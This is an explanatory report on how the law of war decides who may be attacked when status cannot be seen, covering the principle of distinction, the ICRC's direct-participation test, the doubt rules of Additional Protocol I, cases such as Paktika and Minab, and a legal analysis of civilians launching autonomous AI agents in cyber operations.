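# Deciding who is protected in war when status cannot be seen

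## People whose protection depends on something that cannot be seen

The law of war lets soldiers attack some people and forbids them to attack others. Which group a person belongs to often depends on a fact that soldiers cannot see from a distance, such as the job an army has given someone, the organisation a person works for, or the reason a man is digging a hole. The main cases are medics, journalists and civilians who may be helping one side to fight. Soldiers have to infer such facts from what they can observe, and they are sometimes wrong.

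On the morning of 15 June 2008, Naiz Mohamed and his son were digging beside a road in Paktika Province, in eastern Afghanistan. American soldiers were watching from an observation post, and their company commander believed the two were burying a bomb. At 8:00 he authorised warning shots. Father and son kept digging. At 8:02 he ordered his squad to shoot them, and by 8:03 Naiz Mohamed was dead. His son was unhurt. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) recounts the case from the US military's investigation, which found that the two were repairing an irrigation trench by digging out sediment and putting in larger rocks to stop the water from seeping away.

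A better picture might well have saved Mohamed. Four soldiers had looked through several scopes, and none of them could see the trench from the post. A camera overhead would have shown it. But a man can also hide a bomb in an irrigation trench, so even a perfect image would not have shown why he was digging. The squad found out by searching the site on foot, and the investigating officer later interviewed people from Mohamed's family and community to confirm who he was.

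A clearer image could settle some doubts about who is protected. The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers* reports two accounts of a night strike in southern Afghanistan. The district police chief said the dead were farmers loading cucumbers into a taxi, while a US spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives into a van. A sharp enough camera could tell cucumbers from explosives, but no camera could resolve an example in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). In it, a civilian drives a vehicle without knowing that it carries a remote-controlled bomb. He keeps his protection from direct attack because he doesn't know what part he is playing, but on film he would look the same as a driver who knew.

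### The principle of distinction

The principle of distinction applies in all these cases. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians and civilian objects have protected status, which makes a direct attack on them wrong.

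The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Civilians* explains that the treaty defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, broadly defined to include militias and organised resistance movements under a responsible command. The definition does not depend on how a person looks. A combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to an international armed conflict, other than medical and religious personnel. Governments do not grant the legal status of combatant to the rebels they fight in civil wars, so this report uses "fighter" for anyone whom the enemy may lawfully attack because of membership or conduct, whether or not that person has combatant status.

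Fighters can also regain protection by becoming hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". This means they have surrendered, are in enemy hands, or are defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck. This status too can be hard to see. A soldier lying still in a ditch may be unconscious or waiting to shoot.

### What fixes status without showing

Some people's protection depends on their assigned role, which may not be visible. An army medic may wear the same uniform as the riflemen and ride in the same vehicles. The medic is protected because of an assignment to care for the wounded, which a red cross or red crescent armband helps make visible. Roles in armed groups are even harder to identify, since the commander of a raid and the group's bookkeeper may dress alike. The ICRC treats a person who plans, commands or carries out attacks on a lasting basis as having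 a "continuous combat function", and so as a member of the group whom its enemies may attack. The same group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take part in the fighting. People seldom join such groups formally, and uniforms and identity cards do not reliably show who belongs.

Protection can depend just as much on an institutional tie. A reporter who films an advance for a newspaper is a civilian, but a soldier who films it for the army's press office is a combatant, because members of the regular armed forces do not become civilians by doing non-combat work. Both carry cameras and may wear helmets and body armour. Buildings have such ties too, so a former barracks where children now have lessons is a school, even if its outer walls have not changed.

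Protection can also depend on what a person is doing and why. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection while doing so, and the legal test for direct participation depends on how the act is connected to the harm it does and what it is designed to achieve. The ICRC's guidance, which is the organisation's own reading of the law and does not bind states, gives the example of a civilian driving a truck full of ammunition. He is almost certainly taking a direct part if he is delivering it to a firing position at the front line, but not if he is driving it from a factory to a port for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone. A photograph of the truck would not show which journey he is making. The truck is a lawful target on both, but on the way to the port the attacker must count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian and weigh it against the military gain.

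Two crowds blocking a road can look the same from the air, yet whether they are protected can depend on their purpose. Refugees who block the road as they flee stay protected, even if they badly delay an army, because they did not set out to help its enemy. Civilians who block it so that insurgents can escape may lose their protection.

Acts also end, so a correct judgement can become wrong within hours. The guidance mentions people who act as "farmers by day and fighters by night". If such a man holds no lasting role in an armed group, he may be attacked while he is laying a mine but is protected as a civilian while he is hoeing his field the next morning. If he does hold such a role, he may be attacked in the field as well, although his hoeing looks the same in both cases.

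### Cues and how they mislead

Soldiers have to rely on cues. A cue is anything observable from which someone infers status, such as a weapon, a vest marked "press", a pattern of movement, or an entry in an intelligence file. Cues are only evidence of status, and they can fail to match a person's actual status in several ways.

The visible signs that distinguish fighters from civilians may be missing or copied. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2008 that insurgents in Afghanistan wore no uniform or insignia that would set them apart from civilians. Ordinary clothes are the most common sign that a person is a civilian, but any fighter can put them on. The problem is not confined to rebels, since the ICRC counts undercover military operations among the practices that blur the line. Civilians bear some of the harm, because the more fighters wear civilian clothes, the less a nervous soldier can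 infer from them about anyone's status.

Records are also cues, and they go out of date. On 28 February 2026, at least one US missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of the dead were children. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) relays an account that Bloomberg obtained from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence databases still listed it as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. For years, satellite images had shown a playground with sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the military area. At least some analysts had noticed, but nobody had recorded the change in the main database used for targeting.

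That account comes from unnamed officials, since the Pentagon had not published the full inquiry by late September. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, reports that the administration had not accepted blame four months after the strike and quotes President Trump as saying "I don't think it was us." If the officials are right, the people who chose the target in Minab relied on a file that a fresh look at the images would have corrected. That is the opposite of the error in Paktika, where the soldiers at the observation post relied on what they saw and needed to know more about the man.

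The most common problem is probably that fighters and civilians share the same cue. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) draws on about 50 interviews, mainly with American soldiers and veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq, who describe places where the enemy dressed as civilians and civilians carried guns. An article about the clinic's findings in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, notes that a man digging by a road at night may be planting a bomb or working his farm while the air is cool. One veteran quoted there watched a child carry trash across a highway in Iraq, which was harmless but in his training exercises would have been a sign of someone laying a bomb.

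Cars speed towards checkpoints for an especially wide range of innocent reasons. The clinic's interviewees had met drivers whose brakes had failed, who weren't wearing their glasses, who were on the phone or who were drunk, and one who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An army officer guessed that nine times out of ten the people who came too close "just weren't paying attention", and other veterans also said that the behaviour usually turned out to be harmless.

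Soldiers can try to tell whether someone is an attacker by giving warnings and watching how the person responds. US troops learned to shout or signal, then dazzle the person with a light, then show the weapon, then reassess one last time, and only then shoot. The idea is that an innocent person will stop and an attacker will not. This works only if the person notices and understands the warning, and the clinic heard of drivers who had missed warning shots because the radio was on.

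Even when someone plainly ignores a warning, their response can be interpreted in opposite ways. An army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers assume a driver who keeps speeding after a warning shot is breaking the rules on purpose, and so presume bad intent. In the Paktika case, the senior officer who reviewed the investigation drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the father and son had not reacted at all, and that this was "not consistent with what we would expect from an enemy". Both interpretations could be right in their own settings, because a suicide bomber has a reason to drive on through warning shots, while a man caught burying a bomb has a reason to run. How much a reaction reveals about someone's status therefore depends on how often fighters and civilians each react that way, and a soldier new to the district may not know either rate.

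The British campaign group Article 36, in a 2019 policy note against weapons that select human targets from sensor data, argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. This is a sound warning about fixed profiles, whether a machine or a soldier with binoculars applies them, but it seems too strong as a general claim about evidence. The ICRC accepts that fighters may show their function openly through uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons, and that repeated attacks can reveal a lasting role. A rifle is weak evidence that its holder is a fighter where farmers own rifles, but much less has to be inferred about a man firing a mortar at a base.

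### Two ways to be wrong

A soldier who misjudges status can make two kinds of mistake. A mistaken attack, or false positive, is an attack on a protected person whom the soldier took for a fighter, as happened to Naiz Mohamed. A mistaken restraint, or false negative, is a decision to spare a fighter whom the soldier took for a protected person.

In a 2013 review cited by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, the US Defense Department's lessons-learned office called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. This must refer to casualties from coalition fire, since the Taliban and other anti-government forces killed more civilians overall.

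Soldiers can attack someone by mistake without breaking their rules of engagement. *Dangerous feelings*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, draws on 154 declassified reports of incidents in which soldiers had perceived a threat. Investigators concluded that the soldiers had complied with their rules of engagement in 119 incidents and violated them in five; the findings for another 16 were missing or blacked out. One man was shot dead because he was "wandering aimlessly" in the road. The rules allowed force against anyone who posed an imminent threat, so soldiers who honestly misjudged the threat could still be found to have complied.

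Not every civilian death comes from a mistake about status. The Nation's *More Civilians Slaughtered in Afghanistan in US Airstrike* describes three children, aged 8, 10 and 12, who were killed in southern Afghanistan on their way home from gathering animal dung. According to the governor of a neighbouring district, NATO forces had watched insurgents planting bombs there and had aimed at them. If he is right, the attackers identified the insurgents correctly and the children were bystanders. A member of the local tribal council saw holes that seemed to be meant for mines, but no men's bodies. His account supports the governor's claim about the digging but leaves some doubt about whom the strike was aimed at.

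The episode also shows why holding fire is risky. If the governor was right, the next vehicle down that road might have hit a mine. According to Just Security, a former UN official remembered two American field commanders in Afghanistan. One insisted that his unit conduct "proper warfare", meaning aggressive operations. The other would rather risk a bomb going off than kill civilians. They might have agreed on how likely the man with the shovel was to be laying a mine and still given different orders.

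They disagreed partly about how much evidence is enough to treat someone as a fighter, and partly about what to assume when no more evidence is available. Additional Protocol I addresses the second question with a doubt rule, under which a person of uncertain status counts as a civilian. How much either answer protects anyone depends on how well people, and the software that now helps them choose targets, can tell fighters from civilians.

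## The legal test for when a civilian may be attacked

Soldiers cannot judge whether they have enough evidence to attack a civilian until they know what the evidence has to show. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians keep their protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty does not define "direct part". The United States has not ratified the treaty and does not regard this wording as binding custom, although it supports the principle behind it.

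For a long time, armies and courts explained the rule mainly through examples, many of which Schmitt (2010) collected. British military lawyers, for example, wrote that a civilian manning an anti-aircraft gun is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one working in a military vehicle depot is not. The experts the ICRC convened in 2003 also began with examples. They quickly agreed about people who carry out attacks and people who work in munitions factories, but disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone.

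Experts looked for criteria to decide when a civilian is participating directly in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Some wanted to ask whether the person meant to harm the enemy, but others doubted that anyone could tell during combat. Distance from the front line did not work either, because modern weapons let people attack from far away. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires three elements for an act to count as direct participation: a threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

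### Harm, causation and purpose

An act reaches the threshold of harm if it is likely to impair one side's military operations or capacity, even slightly. Shooting at soldiers qualifies, and so does tapping a high command's phones or clearing the enemy's mines. An act with no military effect qualifies only if it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction, so sniping at civilians reaches the threshold but cutting off a town's water does not. Because the harm only has to be likely, an observer needs to know both what the person is doing and its probable result. This is easy to tell when a man fires a mortar, harder when he puts something in a hole, and impossible from outside when he taps a phone line in a basement.

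Schmitt considers this element generally sound but too narrow, partly because it counts harm to the enemy but not help to one's own side. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) quotes his reasoning that war is usually zero-sum, so a contribution to one side typically weakens the other. That is often true, but help is much harder to recognise than harm. Almost anything a civilian does near an army might benefit it, so a test that counted benefits would need some other limit to keep most of the population protected from attack.

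The requirement of direct causation is meant to separate direct participation in hostilities from less direct contributions. The ICRC's guidance says the act must bring about the harm "in one causal step". Planting a bomb meets this requirement, but buying the parts does not, even if an unbroken chain of events connects the purchase to the explosion. Few people in a modern military operation cause harm alone, so the guidance also covers an act that is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation. In a drone strike, the person who illuminates the target, the aircrew who collect the data and the radio operator who passes on the order all take a direct part.

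An act can be essential and still be indirect. A civilian who cooks for an army keeps his protection, even at the front line, although the army can't fight without food. One of several lookouts in an ambush loses his protection, even though the ambush might have succeeded without him. Distance and delay don't decide whether an act is direct either. Someone who lays a mine directly causes the harm it does, even if it explodes much later.

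To apply this element, an observer has to know what will happen next and who else is involved. Someone watching a man carry a crate into a house would need to know whether the crate is for an ambush that night or for storage. The answer can also depend on the attacker. Civilians who stand in a street to block advancing infantry may be taking a direct part in hostilities, because they are a physical obstacle. The ICRC says the same people are not taking a direct part if they stand around a building to deter an air strike, because they are only a legal obstacle to a pilot who could still destroy it. The experts never agreed on how to treat such voluntary shields.

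The remaining element, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A thief who steals army equipment to keep for himself does not meet this requirement, nor does a villager who fights off marauding soldiers. From a distance, the thief may look like a rebel stealing the same equipment for his unit.

The ICRC uses "designed" to refer to the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers making split-second decisions cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives. A man may lay a mine for money, out of hatred or because rebels have threatened his family, and in each case the act is designed to harm an army. Civilians who are forced to take part, and even children, can therefore lose their protection. The ICRC makes an exception for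 people who can't meaningfully be said to be acting, such as a person physically forced to serve as a shield or a driver who doesn't know there is a bomb in his vehicle.

Reading purpose from the act solves only part of the problem. Soldiers don't have to ask why a man wants to bury a bomb, but they still have to find out whether he is burying one. Naiz Mohamed was repairing a trench in Paktika for an entirely peaceful purpose, but nobody at the observation post could see that. The exception for the unwitting driver also makes a person's knowledge relevant again. The ICRC advises soldiers to ask whether the conduct, in its circumstances, "can reasonably be perceived" as designed to support one side. Soldiers can at least try to answer this from what they see, but a reasonable perception can be wrong. If doubt remains, the ICRC presumes that the person is protected.

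### When participation starts and stops

A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as the participation lasts, so it matters when participation begins and ends. The ICRC includes preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it. Loading bombs onto an aircraft counts, even if the plane won't take off until the next day and the crew will pick a target in flight, but moving bombs from a factory to a storehouse for unspecified later use does not.

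Travel counts as participation from the time a person sets out on a particular operation until he has separated himself from it, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other activities. Some experts feared that including the return journey would invite unnecessary attacks. The rule is also hard to apply from the air, since a man walking home unarmed may have hidden a rifle ten minutes ago or may never have owned one. An observer would need to have followed him from the attack to know which.

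### A driver, a lookout, a guard and a bomb-maker

Lawyers still disagree about when a civilian who drives ammunition may be attacked. In 2003 the experts all accepted that a driver delivering straight to an active firing position takes a direct part in hostilities. For other journeys in a combat zone, some thought the enemy could attack the driver even when he was away from the truck, while others thought he kept full civilian protection. British military lawyers treated drivers of military transport as protected, but the Israeli Supreme Court held that a driver loses protection if he takes ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. Under the ICRC's test, the answer depends on whether the delivery is part of a specific operation, so an observer needs to know the cargo, the destination and the plan for using the cargo.

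A US military commission had most of that information when it ruled in 2007 that Salim Hamdan had taken a direct part in hostilities in Afghanistan. Schmitt records that Hamdan had been driving towards a battle with two surface-to-air missiles in his vehicle. The commission also relied on his past deliveries to Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters, and on the fact that only the United States and its partners had aircraft for the missiles to hit. By then Hamdan was a prisoner and the commission knew about the missiles, but a drone crew watching him before his capture might have seen only a vehicle on a road.

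Suppose a man on a roof talks on his phone as a patrol passes. If he is telling ambushers when to fire, his act has all three elements. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops were sheltering, to show attackers their position. The deciding factor was how important her information was to carrying out a concrete operation.

Lawyers disagree more about people who gather intelligence without such an immediate use. In a 2008 appeal judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated passing on military information for a belligerent's immediate use as direct participation, but listed gathering and transmitting it more generally as indirect. The Israeli court counted anyone who collects intelligence on the army as participating directly, even if the intelligence concerns matters beyond the hostilities. Soldiers can see the man's phone, but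 not whom he is calling. He could be telling his sister to stay indoors, and an intercepted call would be better evidence of his status than a sharper picture.

The ICRC considers a private guard outside an army fuel depot a direct participant in hostilities if he defends the depot against enemy forces, whereas defending it against thieves is law enforcement. The legal character of his work can therefore change during the night even though his rifle and post stay the same, and in the dark he may not know whether an intruder is a soldier or a thief.

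Guarding prisoners is just as difficult to classify. The experts mostly regarded guarding captured soldiers as a clear case of direct participation. The ICRC then drew a distinction they had not discussed. It said that a guard takes a direct part when he stops the enemy from freeing the prisoners but not when he stops the prisoners from escaping, although an observer would see an armed man outside a prison in both cases.

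Of the four cases, many soldiers find the bomb-maker's the hardest to accept. According to the ICRC, assembling and storing an improvised bomb in a workshop does not directly cause the harm the bomb later does. The experts agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection because they only build up an army's capacity to fight, but disagreed about whether making improvised bombs or missiles for rebels might be closer to preparing an attack.

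The ICRC's rule on preparation distinguishes a person who builds a bomb for a specific attack, such as one on Tuesday's convoy, from a person who builds it for a stockpile. Soldiers looking through the workshop window could see a half-finished bomb but not whether anyone had chosen a target. If no one has, the enemy may attack the bombs, as it may attack an ammunition truck, but must count the maker's probable death as harm to a civilian.

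### Members of armed groups and the revolving door

In the ICRC's view, someone who works for an armed group stops being a civilian when he takes on a continuous combat function, which can consist of preparing specific attacks as well as carrying them out. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this function before his first attack. Someone who only makes, buys or smuggles weapons such as bombs outside specific operations does not have it, even if he does this work every day for years.

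The ICRC rejected family ties and loose affiliation as signs of membership because they invite error and abuse. But a combat function is also hard to see. An observer needs to know a person's history with the group and whether he is still in it, and he may have left without telling anyone. The experts noted that troops responding to an attack often lack this intelligence and must judge by conduct. Forces planning a strike might have it, in which case they may attack a member even while he is doing nothing hostile.

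A civilian who fights only occasionally gets his protection back after each act, which lawyers call the revolving door. The ICRC defends this as a deliberate part of the law, arguing that such a civilian poses no military threat between attacks and that even repeated participation does not reliably show what he will do next.

Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer, thinks this gives irregular fighters an unfair advantage. He compares a Marine administrative clerk with a driver for an armed group's leader. The enemy may attack the clerk at any time because he belongs to the armed forces and could pick up a rifle. The driver could pick one up too, yet the ICRC's test protects him unless he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer whom Krebsbach quotes, would count people in supply and other support roles as members if they serve under the group's command.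 Bill Boothby, a British military lawyer, called it a "powerful argument" that the imbalance may erode respect for the law and so endanger civilians in the long run.

The US Defense Department took the broader view in its *Law of War Manual*, which Krebsbach examined in its December 2016 version. The manual uses an open list of considerations, such as an act's military significance and whether armies traditionally do that kind of work, rather than three elements that must all be met. It extends direct participation to acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to sustain combat operations. It treats work resembling a supply or support role in a state's army as possible evidence of membership in an armed group, and it does not let people who show a pattern of taking part regain protection between acts. Under this approach, a full-time bomb-maker would probably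 lose his protection altogether.

Nils Melzer, the ICRC lawyer who wrote the guidance, had replied in 2010 to earlier critics, including Watkin. He conceded that a clerk whom the group arms and expects to fight when needed is a member, and that the enemy may attack him at any time. He also thought that people who cook for armed groups usually fight as well, which would narrow the gap between the two approaches in practice. But he would not count people as members if they only provide support. Because most armed groups are informal and secretive, he considered it practically impossible to tell their non-fighting members from civilians who help them.

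Krebsbach answers that a difficult question of fact should not change the law. If intelligence establishes that a driver belongs to the group, he sees no reason to protect the driver, especially when the group created the difficulty by not wearing uniforms. He is right that something can be true but hard to prove. Yet a wider rule also changes what soldiers have to look for. It relies on evidence that a man drives people around or delivers food, which, unlike evidence that he plans attacks or lays mines, does not set him apart from most of his neighbours. The wider rule is therefore likely to produce more mistaken attacks.

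Krebsbach also hopes a broad rule would deter civilians from getting involved. Melzer thought treating unclear cases as direct participation would expose more civilians to mistaken attack. A rule can deter only people who can choose to stay away, and a farmer whose irrigation trench runs beside a military road has little choice.

Watkin's objection to the revolving door is harder to answer. He argued that intelligence officers can infer future conduct from past conduct, and already do so when they decide who has a continuous combat function. The ICRC accepts repeated attacks as evidence of such a function, but it also requires lasting integration into a group, so more proof is needed before someone loses protection even between attacks. Under either approach, it remains unclear how many attacks make a pattern.

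The broader view can also put its supporters' own civilians at risk. Krebsbach points out that civilians help plan operations at American military headquarters every day. Under the manual, an enemy might claim the right to kill such a planner on the way to work or asleep at home, and count the planner's family as collateral damage.

In its 2006 *Targeted Killings* judgment, the Israeli Supreme Court held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians, so it could not rely on membership to justify attacking them between operations. It looked instead at the function each person performed. Someone who operates or services weapons for the fighters, or supervises their use, takes a direct part in hostilities at any distance from the battlefield, while someone who sells the fighters food or gives them money does not. The court also held that a civilian who has made such an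 organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests between them loses protection during the rests as well, because it saw each rest as preparation for the next act.

For a full-time fighter this comes close to the result the ICRC later reached through continuous combat function. *On Target?*, a comment on the judgment, criticises the court for disregarding the direct participation requirement's evidentiary function and so weakening the protection of all civilians. When an army may attack a civilian only while he is fighting, the fighting itself helps to show that it has the right man. An army that may also attack him while he rests has to rely on its records, and an innocent man wrongly listed in them is then at risk even at home. The ICRC's rule for members of armed groups carries the same risk.

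### Launching software that chooses its own attacks

These disputes presuppose that people make the decisions that lead to the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) considers what happens when software makes them. It describes three civilian hackers, modelled partly on the volunteers who joined the IT Army of Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. The first uses a language model to help write an attack script and launches the attack personally. The second runs an AI agent but approves each step before the agent takes it. The paper argues that in both cases a person still carries out the harmful act, and the existing test works.

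The third hacker gives a team of AI agents a goal, such as breaking into the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them to run unsupervised. Over the next hours or days, the system searches for weaknesses, writes code to exploit them and decides when to attack. When the paper appeared in June 2026, nobody had documented civilian hackers using such a system in that war, though Saito and colleagues judged the technical barrier low.

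A mine also does its harm after the person who laid it has gone, but that person has already decided what will set it off. A computer worm likewise follows rules that its maker wrote. The third hacker decides little beyond the goal. Since the system makes a series of decisions between the launch and the damage, Saito and colleagues conclude that the launch does not cause the harm in one step. They also conclude that the launch is not an integral part of a larger operation, because that rule connects the acts of several people who are following a definite plan, and here nobody else is acting and the plan does not yet exist. The test would therefore class the hacker with weapons researchers and financiers, who take part only indirectly and keep their protection. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of the rule.

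The test may not require that conclusion. The ICRC excludes work that merely builds up a capacity to fight, and launching an attack on a named network does more than that. A lawyer could call the system a weapon and the launch an attack. How natural this sounds probably depends on how much the hacker leaves the system to decide. Saito and colleagues distinguish five levels of instruction, from one that fixes the target, the method and every step to one that gives only an objective, such as disrupting a military network's fuel supplies. They find that the causation test works well for detailed instructions but breaks down for vague ones.

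Even if the launch counts as an attack, it is still unclear how long the hacker's participation lasts. When a computer attack requires no travel, the ICRC limits participation to the execution and the preparation that forms part of it. If execution ends at the launch, the hacker is protected again within minutes, possibly before any damage has occurred. If it lasts as long as the system runs, the enemy may lawfully attack a hacker who is eating dinner and no longer controls the system. An observer could not tell from the hacker's behavior which reading is right, or even that an attack was under way.

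A record of the original instructions would at least show what the hacker had decided. Saito and colleagues propose that companies hosting AI agents log how specific each user's instructions were. They concede that the hackers they describe would run the software on their own computers, where no company would keep a log.

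## What the law requires when status is in doubt

An observer can know the legal test for direct participation in hostilities and still be unable to tell whether a particular person meets it. Additional Protocol I has two rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, it "shall be presumed not to be so used".

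The rule for objects is the narrower of the two. It protects a school that may have become a barracks, but not a communications mast, which both armies and civilians normally use. It also applies only to doubt about how the enemy is using a building now, not how it plans to use the building later.

### "Considered" and "presumed"

States negotiated the protocol at a diplomatic conference in Geneva between 1974 and 1977. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) report in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that an earlier draft of Article 50 also used "presumed". The delegates replaced it with "considered" to avoid a clash with the rules on prisoners of war, which presume that certain captives are entitled to prisoner-of-war status. Otherwise, the same man could have been presumed a civilian before his capture and a combatant after it.

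The final text does not say when a soldier can stop presuming that someone is a civilian, and the delegates rejected two amendments that would have done so. Australia proposed that the presumption last until the person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to end once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

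Lawyers still disagree about whether the change of verb matters. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who attended the conference and wrote a commentary on the protocol, thought that "considered" simply means "presumed" here. Nasu and Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, disagree in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published on the academy's law-of-war blog, Articles of War. They argue that a presumption is a lawyer's device, a starting point that holds until someone rebuts it. In their view, "considered" requires less, and a soldier must treat a person as a civilian only when mixed indications give him a reason for doubt.

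This difference matters most when a soldier feels sure but shouldn't. The company commander in Paktika believed that Naiz Mohamed was burying a bomb. If the doubt rule applies only when an attacker notices conflicting signs, it does little to restrain a commander who has noticed only the suspicious ones. Mohamed's protection would then have depended mainly on the separate duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. A starting presumption would have required the commander to ask what showed that Mohamed was a fighter, however confident he felt.

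The rule for objects was more contentious at the conference than the rule for people. Some delegates wanted an exception for buildings in "contact zones", where opposing troops face each other and often shelter in houses. The conference rejected it, although its rapporteur warned against requiring "something we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to". The American delegation doubted that a soldier risking his life would presume a suspicious building was civilian. This was one reason the United States never joined the protocol.

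### How much doubt is too much

Schmitt and Schauss reject the reading that the slightest doubt forbids an attack, because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. Under that reading, soldiers could almost never shoot at anyone out of uniform. Hardly anyone defends attacks based on guesswork, either. Between these extremes lies a wide range of doubt, and states and courts have given different answers about how much should forbid an attack.

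When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the doubt rule applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information available to him. It also declared that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. As Schmitt and Schauss observe, the amount of doubt that bars an attack therefore depends partly on military circumstances. A patrol under fire and a crew watching from a safe distance could have the same evidence about a man on a roof and lawfully make different decisions.

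Norway's military manual explicitly provides for soldiers to weigh doubt against the consequences of not attacking, once they have taken all feasible precautions. If a man seems to be carrying shells to a mortar that is hitting a village, people could die within minutes if soldiers hold fire. The soldiers could therefore act on weaker evidence than they would need to attack a man asleep in a house, whom they could watch for another day. If a second look could settle the question, soldiers have to take it before they start weighing anything.

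The standard international lawyers cite most often comes from the 2003 criminal judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. The judges repeated the doubt rule but added that, when a victim's status was doubtful, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

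That test is for punishing someone afterwards, and a criminal court gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. A soldier who attacked someone he should have spared could therefore be acquitted if a reasonable person might have made the same mistake. Some military lawyers have nevertheless carried the test over into instructions for soldiers. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, Articles of War, 2025) describes a military manual that protects a person until the armed forces are "sure that he or she is not" a civilian, and cites Galić in the same provision. Being sure is a much higher standard than having a reasonable belief.

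Expert manuals also have not settled how much doubt should prevent an attack. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare defines it as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire, which gives little guidance to a soldier who is unsure what a reasonable attacker would do. The ICRC asks soldiers to be as certain as they reasonably can in the circumstances, considering the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to their own side or to protected people.

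Armies can set a firmer standard for themselves. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American rules of engagement required positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty" that a target was lawful. In 2013 the US government went further and required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy, which can be stricter than the law, and complain that the word "positive" wrongly suggests a fixed legal threshold.

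Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, would vary the legal threshold for an attack with the type of target, using levels borrowed from US constitutional law on searches. Soldiers could attack regular enemy troops and equipment on reasonable suspicion. They would need probable cause to attack an object that normally serves civilian purposes. To attack a civilian who seems to be taking part in hostilities, they would need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that he is more likely than not taking part. Away from any active battlefield, Corn would require something like clear and convincing proof. Soldiers could at least learn these rules before going on patrol.

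Schmitt and Schauss prefer a sliding scale. They multiply the value of the attacker's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, which depends partly on whether he has identified the target correctly. They also multiply the harm of hitting a protected person by mistake by the probability of doing so. The attack is lawful if the first product is larger. An attack that would disrupt the enemy's command during a battle might therefore be lawful despite a significant risk of misidentification, while the same risk might make an attack on a low-level fighter unlawful.

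Weighing expected gain against expected harm could permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. Suppose officers value killing an enemy commander ten times as much as avoiding the death of a civilian mistaken for him. Suppose also that the strike will certainly kill whoever is in the room, and that the commander's death would certainly have the desired effect. Even if there is only a one in ten chance that the man in the room is the commander, the weighing permits the attack, because the expected gain (10 × 0.1 = 1) exceeds the expected harm (1 × 0.9 = 0.9). Yet it is hard to see how anyone who kills him on that basis has "considered" him to be a civilian.

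Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, and they accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack. They also point out that the rule of proportionality already involves a similar comparison, since it allows more expected harm to bystanders when the military gain is larger. But proportionality applies when the attacker is aiming at a lawful target and other people are nearby. Under the sliding scale, the doubt is about whether the target is lawful, so a valuable enough objective could make up for weak evidence about who the person is. Norway's manual carries some of the same risk, though it requires soldiers to exhaust their precautions first.

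### Doubt about what a civilian is doing

Article 50(1) refers to doubt about whether a person is a civilian. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities is still a civilian, so a soldier may be certain that a man is a civilian but unsure what he is doing with his shovel. Read literally, the article does not cover that doubt.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on the law of cyber operations, accepts as customary law that a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Some of its experts thought that this presumption did not necessarily extend to doubt about a person's conduct. The ICRC applies it to doubt about both status and conduct.

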